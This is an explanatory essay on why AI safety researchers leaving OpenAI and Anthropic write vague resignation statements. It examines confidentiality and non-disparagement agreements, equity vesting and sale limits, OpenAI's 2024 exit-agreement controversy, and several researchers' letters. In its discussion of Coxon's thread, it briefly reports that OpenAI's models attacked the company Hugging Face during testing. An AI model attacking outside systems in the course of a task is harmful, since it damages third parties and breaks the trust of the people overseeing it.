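# What departing AI safety researchers' public statements leave vague, and why

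## How a researcher leaves an AI company, and what still binds them

A resignation statement is a public post, letter or essay in which someone announces or explains their departure from an AI company. Safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published quite a few, and many hint at trouble inside the company without naming an incident, decision or person. What departing researchers can safely say depends partly on agreements they signed, sometimes years earlier, and partly on shares they may not yet be able to sell.

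OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, makes Gemini. Some of their safety researchers test new models before release to see, for instance, whether a model could help a user break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Some look for training methods that keep a model's behaviour close to what its developers intended, or study a model's internals to work out why it gives the answers it does. Others draft the company's rules on what has to happen before it releases a dangerous system.

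This work puts researchers close to the facts outsiders most want, such as how an unreleased model did on its tests, how long the testing lasted, and who overruled whom about a launch date. Most of this information is not public, and researchers normally promise when they join to keep it confidential.

### The papers signed on joining

The promise is usually made in a document with a long title. Perkins Coie's *Primer on California Proprietary Information and Inventions Agreements*, a law firm's guide for start-ups, lists several versions of that title. Another firm's guide, Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Protecting a Tech Company's Technology and Other Employment Terms*, recommends that every employee complete the agreement at the start of the job. Much of the agreement's purpose is to assign what the employee invents at work to the company, so that the company can prove to an investor or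 a buyer that it owns its technology. The agreement also covers confidentiality, which is the part that matters for a resignation statement.

A confidentiality duty is a contractual or legal duty not to reveal a company's non-public information, whether or not it is unflattering. Elinfonet's *Confidentiality & Invention-Assignment Agreement*, a template for employers in general, shows how broad such a duty can be, though an AI company's own form may differ. The information it covers includes techniques, designs, software, data and finances, as well as non-public information about product development, security systems, labour relations and personnel. The employee may disclose this information only as the job requires, and this restriction continues after employment ends.

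So the duty in the template covers more than trade secrets such as a formula or a piece of code. "Product development" plausibly includes when a team finished testing a model, and "personnel matters" plausibly includes who left the team and who replaced them. The template also covers confidential information belonging to third parties whom the company has agreed to protect. For an AI researcher, the third party could be a customer, or an outside body that tested a model under its own agreement. In those cases, the company's permission alone would not free the researcher to speak.

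Some employees also sign a non-disparagement clause when they join, which forbids them to criticize the company, even when the criticism is true or based on public facts. This is much stricter than defamation law, which generally protects true statements. McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had put standard non-disparagement terms in some employment contracts outside the United States and, by default, in severance agreements everywhere, but had begun to remove them.

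### The papers signed on leaving

Such clauses are more common in severance agreements. When a company dismisses someone or lays them off, it often offers severance pay, typically some weeks' or months' salary, in exchange for a general release. In the release, the employee gives up legal claims against the company, such as claims over unpaid wages, discrimination or a broken contract, and often makes further promises.

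Someone who signs a release in the narrow sense gives up the right to sue but can still speak publicly. The limits on speech come from promises attached to the release, which may include a non-disparagement clause and sometimes a term that forbids the signer to mention the agreement at all. Anthropic's agreements had at least some terms of the second kind, since McCandlish also said in the statement that people who had signed a non-disparagement agreement were now free to say so, regardless of any earlier non-disclosure term.

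A researcher who resigns, unlike one who is dismissed, usually has no claim to severance, so the company has little to offer in exchange for a signature, and the researcher can decline to sign anything new. OpenAI was the big exception. For years it pressed departing staff to accept a lifelong non-disparagement promise by threatening equity they had already earned, as *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* describes. It did so until May 2024, when it released most former staff from the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

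A researcher who declines to sign the exit papers is still bound by the confidentiality agreement they signed when they joined. They can therefore truthfully say that they signed no non-disparagement clause and still be unable to tell the public what happened in a particular meeting.

### What a leaver keeps and loses

A large part of a researcher's pay at these companies can come as equity, which means shares or rights that work roughly like shares. The company promises an amount at the outset, and the employee earns it by staying, a process called vesting. Employees who leave normally lose their unvested equity, the part they haven't yet earned.

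Take an invented grant of 4,800 shares over four years. Nothing vests until the end of month 12, when a quarter of the grant (1,200 shares) vests at once. The remaining 3,600 then vest at 100 a month until the end of month 48. The wait before the first vesting date is the "cliff", and Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, describes the usual version in the same terms, a year's wait for the first 25%. A researcher who left at the end of each of these months would stand as follows:

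| Leaves after | Vested shares kept | Unvested shares lost |
|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 0 | 4,800 |
| Month 18 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Month 50 | 4,800 | 0 |

A researcher who leaves at month 4 has not reached the cliff and keeps no shares. One who leaves at month 18 keeps the 1,200 shares that vested at the cliff, plus 100 for each of the six months after it. By month 50 the whole grant has vested, so a researcher who leaves then keeps all of it. But a company that wants to keep someone will often have made further grants by then, each with its own vesting schedule.

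Some AI companies have shortened or removed the cliff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had cut its wait from the standard twelve months to six in April 2025 and ended it that December, and that Elon Musk's company xAI had made a similar change over the summer. According to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025), the stated aim was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived. With no cliff and equal monthly vesting, the employee who leaves at month 4 would keep 400 shares of the invented grant. The other two rows would not change.

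The sums at stake can be very large. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports, from the filing Anthropic made before selling shares to the public, that holders of its stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed, in this case very low, price) had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026. About $73 billion of that had vested through service, but roughly $46 billion had not, and employees who left would ordinarily forfeit their part of the unvested amount. The filing does not break the total down by person, so it does not show how much any one safety researcher stood to lose.

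Employees who quit a job that pays in equity normally lose their unvested shares, whether they leave silently or publish detailed criticism. This gives them a reason to stay longer, but not by itself a reason to be vague when they leave. Vested shares raise a harder problem, because a former employee can own them without being able to sell them.

### Why vested shares may be hard to sell

Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Alphabet, which anyone can trade on a stock exchange. Shares in a private company have no such market, and the company can control who buys them. OpenAI (2025) warned in a public notice that nobody may transfer its equity without its written consent and that any attempt is void. The rule also covers pledges, so a former employee needs permission to use the shares as security for a loan. According to the notice, American securities law also limits the resale of privately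 offered shares. Anthropic (2026), while still private, published a similar rule that voided any sale its board had not approved.

To turn vested shares in such a company into cash, a researcher has to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for holders to sell some of their shares, or get the company's consent to a private sale. Goldman (2024) reported on a tender offer in which about 400 current and former OpenAI employees could sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each. At that price, the 1,800 shares held by the hypothetical researcher who left at month 18 would have been worth $378,000.

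Later offers were bigger. In April 2026 Anthropic completed one worth about $4.66 billion, open to selected shareholders including current and former employees, according to a company filing reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI used its own money to buy about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. The company has a large say in when such an offer happens and who may take part, so a former employee can depend on its goodwill for years after leaving.

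Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026), but not all of them could be sold that day. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains the lock-up, an agreement by existing holders not to sell for a fixed period after a listing. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages and covers both current and former employees. Eligible holders could sell 10% of their covered shares on the first trading day and may sell a further 35% once the company has published its annual results for 2026. An eligible holder with 1,800 covered shares could sell 180 on the first day, 630 after the results and the remaining 990 later.

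Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after those two openings, current employees will also have to fix the number of shares, the price and the date in writing at least 30 days before a sale, and many of them at least 60. This is inconvenient, but Anthropic's calendar is published, while OpenAI's people still need an invitation to sell, which the company can decline to send. OpenAI's listing has slipped to the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

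### Two duties that people often confuse

Public discussion of these departures tends to run the confidentiality duty and the non-disparagement clause together as "an NDA". They forbid different things, and the easiest way to see it is to run the same sentences through both. Suppose a researcher has just left an invented AI company and wants to publish three sentences, all of them true or sincerely meant:

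- "In March, management cut the safety testing of the new model from six weeks to nine days." Nobody outside the company knows this.
- "The company released its last model without publishing any safety report, and that was reckless." Everyone knows about the missing report, and the judgement is the researcher's own.
- "The safety team has forty-one members." The company has never published the number, and it is neither good news nor bad.

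The table assumes a confidentiality duty as broad as the one in Elinfonet's template and a non-disparagement clause that covers any damaging remark. It does not cover protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger that the law protects people from retaliation for making, if they report to the right recipient and meet the required conditions.

| Sentence | Breaches the confidentiality duty? | Breaches the non-disparagement clause? |
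|---|---|---|
| Testing cut to nine days | Yes | Very probably |
| Release without a report was reckless | No | Yes |
| Forty-one members | Yes | No |

The sentence about testing does not criticise the company, but it would damage the company's reputation, and its truth is no defence under either promise. Calling the release reckless is harsh, but it reveals nothing that newspaper readers did not already know, so the confidentiality duty does not cover it. Stating the size of the team harms nobody, but it still counts as disclosing non-public information about personnel. A company would be unlikely to sue over it, but a careful researcher with legal advice might cut it anyway.

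A researcher who resigned and signed nothing on leaving is bound only by the agreement they signed on joining. They are not allowed to mention the nine days, but they may call the company reckless, name the executive they hold responsible if that person's role is public, cite every public fact that supports the charge, and list what they think should change. The confidentiality duty therefore allows much more than a line like "I have lost confidence in the direction of the company." That line might still breach a strict non-disparagement clause, because it criticizes the company even though it gives no specifics.

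Many departing researchers could therefore legally be much more specific than that. They also face pressures that don't come from a contract, such as having friends still on the team or needing another job in a small field. Given these constraints, why do so many of them hint instead of speaking plainly?

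## What the statements say and what they leave out

Some of these statements rely less on hints than their reputation suggests, and they are vague in different ways. A resignation statement is specific to the extent that it tells the reader what happened, who decided it, when, on what evidence, and what should change.

The invented sentence about management cutting a model's safety testing in March gives an event and a date. It partly answers who decided, because "management" narrows the field to a few people. It gives no evidence, though a reader would assume the author saw the schedule, and it doesn't propose a change. Even a sentence that could seriously embarrass a company leaves two questions open, so nobody should expect a farewell post to answer all five. The first question does need an event or a decision that a reporter could ask the company about, which "Safety has suffered" doesn't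 provide. A missing answer doesn't prove that the author withheld one, since the author may not have had one to give.

### Seven statements, five questions

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike led the company's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much more capable than people. Both left in May 2024. John Schulman, another co-founder, moved to Anthropic that August. Rosie Campbell announced her departure in November. She worked on policy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Steven Adler, who had led safety work for product launches, also left in November but didn't announce it until late January 2025, as BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'* noted.

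The other two worked at Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma led its Safeguards Research team until February 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, before any of his equity had vested. Coxon worked on pretraining rather than safety research. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text.

| Author | What happened? | Who decided? | When? | On what evidence? | What should change? |
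|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Nothing reported | Nobody | No date | None | Nothing |
| Leike | Safety lost out to products; his team ran short of computing power | "OpenAI leadership" | "Past years" and recent months | His own experience | More work on preparing for the next models; a company that puts safety first |
| Schulman | He denies a lack of support for alignment research | Himself | No date | His own word | Nothing |
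| Campbell | OpenAI dissolved a team; unspecified "shifts" | Nobody named | The past year or so | Her own experience | Four pieces of general advice |
| Adler | A race between companies; no single event | Nobody named | No date | His claim that no company has solved alignment | More candour from companies about the regulation needed |
| Sharma | "Pressures to set aside what matters most" | Nobody named | "Throughout my time here" | Two internal documents he cannot share | Nothing asked of Anthropic |
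| Coxon | A race between companies; no event inside either one | Both companies, no person | The past three years | Private remarks by unnamed insiders; one public incident | Pacing agreements, perhaps a temporary ban on more capable models |

None of the seven researchers blames a named person for a decision. Leike comes closest, referring to "OpenAI leadership". Sutskever names four executives, but only to say that he trusts them. Adler and Coxon, who say the most about the whole industry, report the least about specific events at work.

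Coxon posted on Tuesday 8 September, US time, though news reports disagree about the day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, gave Monday, Outlook Business gave Wednesday, AP gave Tuesday, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave "late Tuesday". The Indian outlet Mathrubhumi had the text online by 9:50 on Wednesday morning, Indian time, which was 9:20 on Tuesday evening in California. The copy of the post that Harici (2026) embedded is dated 9 September, which fits a late Tuesday post in the US seen from a time zone further east.

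### Five recurring omissions

The most common gap is an incident at the company that the writer hints at but doesn't describe in enough detail for an outsider to look up. Campbell told her colleagues that she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last ~year" and by the loss of people who had shaped the company's culture, but she didn't list the shifts. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* called her announcement "much vaguer" than the one Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, had published a month earlier. That is a little unfair, because she gave Brundage's departure and the dissolution of the AGI Readiness team as her reasons for leaving. She didn't say who dissolved the team or why.

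Campbell had first posted her message on OpenAI's internal chat, where most readers would have known which shifts she meant. Schulman's note and Sharma's letter also went to colleagues before the public saw them. Some of what looks like hinting may come from this change of audience, because colleagues don't usually explain recent events at work, such as a reorganisation, to each other.

Coxon wrote for the public from the start, and his thread has the same gap. He declared that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly", but he cited only one incident, which the press had already covered. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing that summer. His inside evidence was that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in interviews "express fear privately". He didn't identify them or describe a conversation. The Next Web's *An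 Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* called his argument "more specific than the summary suggests". That is fair to his reasoning. For instance, he wrote that many at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger and raced anyway because they trusted no one else to act responsibly. But this is a judgement about two workplaces, and neither company could confirm or deny it as it could a date.

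Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), answered Coxon in public. According to Nolan, Hubinger agreed that staff fear AI could kill everyone, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). His statement about the lack of a plan is easier to check than anything Coxon wrote about Anthropic, and he made it while still working there.

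Leike's thread shows a second kind of omission, the unspecified disagreement, in which an author reports a dispute without giving the two positions. Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about "core priorities for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He also wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He gave more detail than most departing researchers, complaining that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and listing areas he thought deserved more of the company's effort, including security and monitoring. But he didn't say what he had asked for or how the leaders had answered.

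When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had at the time, according to The Decoder. Leike didn't mention this promise in his thread. If he had cited it alongside his complaint, reporters would have had a number to ask OpenAI about.

Three months later Schulman gave almost the opposite impression. In the note quoted in The Independent's *ChatGPT creator quits OpenAI to join arch rival AI startup Anthropic*, he wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not why he was leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". He called the decision personal and said he wanted to return to hands-on technical work. Both men could be right, since OpenAI may have changed its spending between May and August, or they may have had different teams in mind. Neither gave a figure, so outsiders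 cannot resolve the difference from their statements.

A third omission is the source of pressure. Some statements mention that people felt pushed but don't identify who or what pushed them. Sharma's letter is the clearest example. Adler did name a source, in a sentence or two. NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* (2025) summarises posts in which he argued that a company may want to develop AGI responsibly, but competition pushes everyone to speed up. OODA Loop's *Another OpenAI researcher quits* quotes him calling the race "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He also warned that faster racing makes it less likely that anyone solves alignment in time. But he didn't describe any occasion on which competition changed what OpenAI did.

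Some departing researchers promise details later, and these may only be about a new job, though readers easily expect revelations. Sutskever's statement, which investingLive reproduced, ends by mentioning his next project, which he says means a lot to him personally and "about which I will share details in due time". When Schulman left Anthropic early in 2025, he said he would share more details about his new job within weeks. Only Sharma's promise could plausibly cover what he had seen at work. In a preface he later added to his letter, he wrote that there was a lot he wanted to share and that readers would hear from him soon.

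Readers had reason to look for more in Sutskever's farewell statement than he wrote. In November 2023 he had helped remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then apologised when Altman returned within days. "What did Ilya see?" became a common refrain, according to Fortune (2024). His farewell six months later didn't suggest that he had seen anything alarming. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike, who had led the same team with him, published his complaint about safety culture a few days later. By September 2026, Lichtenberg was describing Sutskever's resignation as one that came amid disputes over safety (*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). There may well have been such disputes, but Sutskever's statement doesn't mention them.

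The last omission is harder to notice. Many authors warmly praise their colleagues and warn of general danger in the same text, but don't explain how the two fit together. Adler called his four years "a wild ride", wrote that he would miss many parts of it, and then described himself as "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". Campbell was glad that OpenAI had supported her "slightly weird" kind of policy research, and advised the colleagues she was leaving to say true things even when they are inconvenient. She may have been hinting that people at OpenAI had stopped doing so, or giving the sort of advice anyone might give on a last day. Her praise makes the harsher reading less likely but doesn't rule it out. Coxon is the exception, since the thread as Mathrubhumi reproduced it contains no thanks.

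### Sharma's letter, line by line

Sharma's letter has nearly all of these omissions, and one of its footnotes changes how one should read them. He posted the letter on X on 9 February 2026, his last day, and republished it that week with all four footnotes in his blog post *Why I Left Anthropic*.

He opens with thanks and says Anthropic's people inspired him with, among other things, their "willingness to make difficult decisions and stand for what is good", but he doesn't say which decisions he means.

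Sharma then lists his work, in the most concrete passage of the letter. He studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. He developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and got them into production. He also wrote an early safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Outsiders can follow up some of this. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) described a study that Sharma and his co-authors had published the week before, which used 1.5 million Claude conversations to examine how using an AI assistant can weaken people's own judgement. Sharma adds that he is especially proud of recent efforts to help the company live up to its values through "internal transparency mechanisms". He doesn't explain what the mechanisms were or what made them necessary.

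Sharma then turns to his reasons for leaving, with the sentence most newspapers quoted, "The world is in peril." He says the danger comes "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from a series of interconnected crises. In the first footnote, he explains that some people call this a "poly-crisis" with a "meta-crisis" underneath it, and recommends a book on the subject. The most famous line in the letter is therefore a view about civilisation that Sharma could have held in any job, not an accusation against Anthropic. The sentence after it, that human wisdom must grow as fast as human power, is just as general.

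The only criticism of Anthropic comes a few lines later. Sharma writes that throughout his time there he kept noticing how hard it is to "let our values govern our actions". He has seen this in himself, in the organisation, and in society at large. About the organisation, he adds only that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

He says "constantly," so he doesn't mean a single bad week. But he doesn't say whether the pressure came from investors, customers, competitors, a launch schedule or the company's executives. "What matters most" could be safety testing, honesty with the public or something less tangible. The clause could also literally describe a company that felt the pressure every day and resisted it every time. Even "commercial pressures" would have been more informative, and it is hard to see what secret that phrase would have revealed.

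In the second footnote, attached to this clause, Sharma reports that he wrote about the matter in greater detail in two documents. One was called *Planning for Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds*, and the other, going by its title, was about using openness and accountability inside the company to strengthen its safety mission. He says he would like to share them but that confidentiality agreements prevent him. People inside Anthropic could presumably read them. The titles sound more like proposals than reports of an incident, though titles are weak evidence of what documents contain.

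The rest of the letter concerns his own life. He wants to work in a way that feels "fully in my integrity", to take up questions that seem essential to him, and perhaps to study for a poetry degree and practise "courageous speech". In a third footnote he recalls reading a Mary Oliver poem to three colleagues at a team retreat in August 2024. This is the only work event in the letter for which he gives a date and names the people present. He closes with another poem, and the blog preface announces a period of silence.

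### How the press read the letter

Reporters noticed the gaps at once. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* called Sharma's letter a "cryptic warning". Landymore's *Doom and Gloom* described it as "painfully devoid of specifics". PC Gamer ran *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*. "Vaguepost" is slang for a post that hints at drama without explaining it. The article also quotes an X user who called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre". Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* described Sharma's deep concern for "… something".

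Gizmodo's writer quoted the first footnote and spent several paragraphs on the book it recommends. PC Gamer's writer counted all four footnotes. Neither mentioned the second, where Sharma gives his reason for not going into detail. The full text that Hawley reprinted has no footnotes, so her readers couldn't have known about it. The mockery was still partly deserved, because the confidentiality agreements covered two documents, and Sharma could have written a plainer sentence without quoting either.

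Some reporters filled the gaps themselves. Global News listed bioterrorism and sycophancy among the crises that had made Sharma leave, although he had mentioned both as problems he was proud to have worked on. Scripps News connected his letter to "broader existential risks tied to advanced AI systems", although he had specifically written that AI was only part of the problem. Gizmodo asked Anthropic for comment but had no reply by publication. It is hard to know what Anthropic could usefully have said, since the letter described no event for it to confirm or dispute.

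How far a statement travelled seems to have had little to do with how much it disclosed. Lichtenberg compared the view counts on X in September 2026:

| Author | Views | Period counted |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | More than 100 million | Within days |
| Leike | 6.1 million | Not given |
| Sharma | About 1 million | First 48 hours |

The periods differ, so the ratios are rough, but a few days' difference wouldn't explain why Coxon had about sixteen times as many views as Leike. Coxon's count also kept rising and had passed 150 million when Fortune (2026) reported it. The two posts differ on the five questions, although Lichtenberg called Leike's "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Leike described how one company had treated a team he led, while Coxon described a race between companies and proposed ways to slow it. Lichtenberg attributed the gap in views mostly to timing. Coxon posted when large majorities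 of Americans already opposed new data centres, and being widely shared makes a post look more credible.

Coxon's post reached a huge audience, and the Fortune reporter who covered the reaction complained that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Coxon did make some suggestions. He wanted American companies to agree on a slower pace, thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and urged researchers to call for different conditions. Most of this is work for governments and AI companies, so it gives a worried member of the public little to act on.

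### A statement that names a decision

The same week Sharma left Anthropic, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI and explained why in a *New York Times* essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." Her work had covered both safety and how OpenAI priced its models. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous*, Sharma had warned of a "vague, unnamed crisis", whereas Hitzig had warned of something real and imminent.

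Her essay answers the first question by naming OpenAI's decision to introduce advertising in ChatGPT, and it explains step by step how she expects this to do harm. People tell chatbots about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God. An advertiser that could draw on these conversations might manipulate them in ways that, she wrote, "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". OpenAI had published principles meant to stop this, and Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow them but doubted that later ones would. Her reason, in a passage The Decoder quoted, was that the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She also thought that OpenAI might already be bending its principles to keep people using the product, and that this could make users more dependent on it.

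Hitzig is just as definite about what should change. She suggests that OpenAI could subsidise everyone else with what businesses pay instead of relying on advertisements, give an independent body real power over how the company uses people's data, or let users control the data themselves through a cooperative. In the reprint of her essay, she gives the example of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide, case by case, whether researchers may use their health records.

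In a few years, anyone will be able to check whether Hitzig was right about the incentives by seeing whether OpenAI's advertisements have stopped following its published principles. Her argument also needs no inside information, because it rests on a decision OpenAI had made public, what people obviously type into chatbots, and reasoning about how businesses behave.

Hitzig's task was easier than Sharma's or Campbell's because she objected to a product decision that the company had announced. A researcher uneasy about a slow change in how colleagues weigh risks has no announcement to point to, and would have to describe meetings and internal documents to be equally concrete. So Hitzig's essay is good evidence that someone can leave an AI company and publish a detailed criticism, at least when the decision is already public, but weaker evidence that the other authors could have done the same.

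### Who is missing from the sample

All seven authors published something, and journalists noticed it. Many researchers leave without publishing anything or attracting press coverage. Nolan (2025) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, claimed nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term risks had left. Only a handful of them appear here. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's Safety Systems team, announced his departure in July 2026, and Josh Achiam, who had led its Mission Alignment team, has reportedly left as well, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. Neither departure drew as much public attention as Coxon's.

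Others write a line or two about their next job when they leave. Hawley reported that Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, who left Anthropic shortly before Sharma, wrote that they wanted to "start something new". Dylan Scandinaro, who went from Anthropic to OpenAI to run its preparedness work, mentioned the risk of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI in general but did not complain about Anthropic. Such short notes are common in any industry and aren't evidence of hidden trouble.

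The sample excludes researchers who left without commenting publicly, so it could overstate or understate how serious departing researchers' complaints are. Some of those who stayed silent may have had no complaint, and others may have had the most serious ones and decided they couldn't safely publish them. The sample is also uneven across companies, with five people from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and none from Google DeepMind.

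Fame also skews the sample, because "The world is in peril" fits in a headline more easily than a careful account of how a company allocates computing power. Brundage's announcement, which TweakTown found more specific than Campbell's, isn't among the seven. If detailed statements attract fewer readers than dramatic ones, departing researchers as a group may be less vague than their best-known posts suggest.

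## The view that non-disparagement clauses keep them quiet

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, his first public statement was just "I resigned." Other former staff said little or nothing, and for several days outsiders wondered whether OpenAI had forced him and Ilya Sutskever out, or whether the two were protesting against some secret project. Piper (2024) reported a more ordinary reason for the silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, an article for the American news site Vox. She had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives.

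Her finding suggests a general explanation for vague resignation statements, which is that departing researchers have promised not to criticise their employer. The evidence for this is very good for OpenAI up to May 2024, thinner for Anthropic, and recent and incomplete for Google DeepMind in Britain.

### What OpenAI asked its leavers to sign

OpenAI's staff had little chance to anticipate the agreement. Vox obtained the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled their equity. These required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose the units they had already earned. A general release gives up the right to sue, but the long "General Release and Separation Agreement" that leavers received also included a non-disparagement clause with no end date. According to the excerpts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, they also had to keep the terms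 secret "now and forever". Piper understood this to mean that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it.

The excerpts forbid "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They contain no exception for true statements. Anyone who broke the promise would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit, so on paper a former employee could owe more than they owned for a single critical blog post.

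The damages term helps the clause view explain why departing researchers hint at criticism. A strict ban alone should lead to silence or praise, since even a vague complaint can breach it. But if the amount a person owes depends on the harm done, someone who had signed and still badly wanted to signal something would have a good reason to be vague, because a vague remark is much safer than one that gives reporters a date and a name.

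OpenAI also gave people little time to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the deadline for keeping the equity was 60 days. A former employee who missed the first deadline would presumably have needed OpenAI to reissue the papers before the second. When one asked for another week to review them, a representative answered that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and that it was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

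Most of the former employees gave in, according to Vox. One man refused the first agreement and found a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped telling him it could cancel his equity and told him instead that it would exclude him from future tender offers. Piper was struck that the company had switched threats without defending the legality of the first one.

### Altman's apology and the signatures

OpenAI first responded to Piper after she had published. A spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

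Sam Altman apologised on 18 May, a day after the story. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Four days later Vox published signed documents. Kwon himself and Diane Yoon, the vice-president in charge of personnel, had signed a separation letter that required a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the last page were his. Those documents contained the 60-day rule and also let the company reduce the vested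 equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion".

Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. They don't quite prove it, because chief executives sign plenty of corporate papers they haven't read closely, and OpenAI didn't answer when Vox asked about the apparent contradiction. They do prove that the power to take equity back was part of the company's legal structure, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was an oversight in a template. What Altman knew hardly made a difference to the people leaving, who received the same emails either way. It also matters little that OpenAI never carried out the threat, because a company rarely has to if nearly everyone signs.

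On 22 May OpenAI announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the old ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause the company also promises not to disparage the employee. OpenAI could have waived its own rights under those clauses too, but chose not to. Mutual clauses are usually negotiated, so the exception probably covered a few senior people, whom OpenAI didn't name.

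The company also wrote to former staff individually, assuring them that it hadn't cancelled their vested units and wouldn't, whether or not they had signed. Judging by the excerpts that recipients posted under the canary proposal, OpenAI told some of them that it was "releasing" them from the non-disparagement provision, but told others only that it "does not intend to enforce" their agreement, which is weaker because intentions can change. One recipient couldn't tell what legal force an informal email had, because her original agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both parties.

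The date of the release limits how much the clause can explain. Of the five OpenAI authors compared earlier, only Sutskever and Leike published their statements before it. John Schulman, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler all left after OpenAI said it had dropped the clause, so it probably doesn't explain any vagueness in their statements unless they signed something non-standard. Leike published his complaint about safety culture on 17 May, the day of Piper's story, even though OpenAI had not yet released anyone. He had only just resigned, so if the 60-day deadline applied to him, it was still weeks away.

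### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign the exit agreement, so his case gives some idea of what refusing was like for someone who expected to lose money by it.

Kokotajlo explained himself in a LessWrong discussion that the user simeon_c had started by asking whether donors should compensate him. He found the equity hard to value but guessed that it "would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". He meant that it was worth between five and six times everything else his family owned. TIME later valued the equity at about $2 million. OpenAI's promise in May covered people who hadn't signed, so refusing may have cost him less than he expected.

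He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, but added that he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say and that media attention scared him a little. So he gave up, or thought he was giving up, most of his family's wealth to keep an option he had no immediate plan to use. Few people would do that, which is the best argument that the clause silenced many others.

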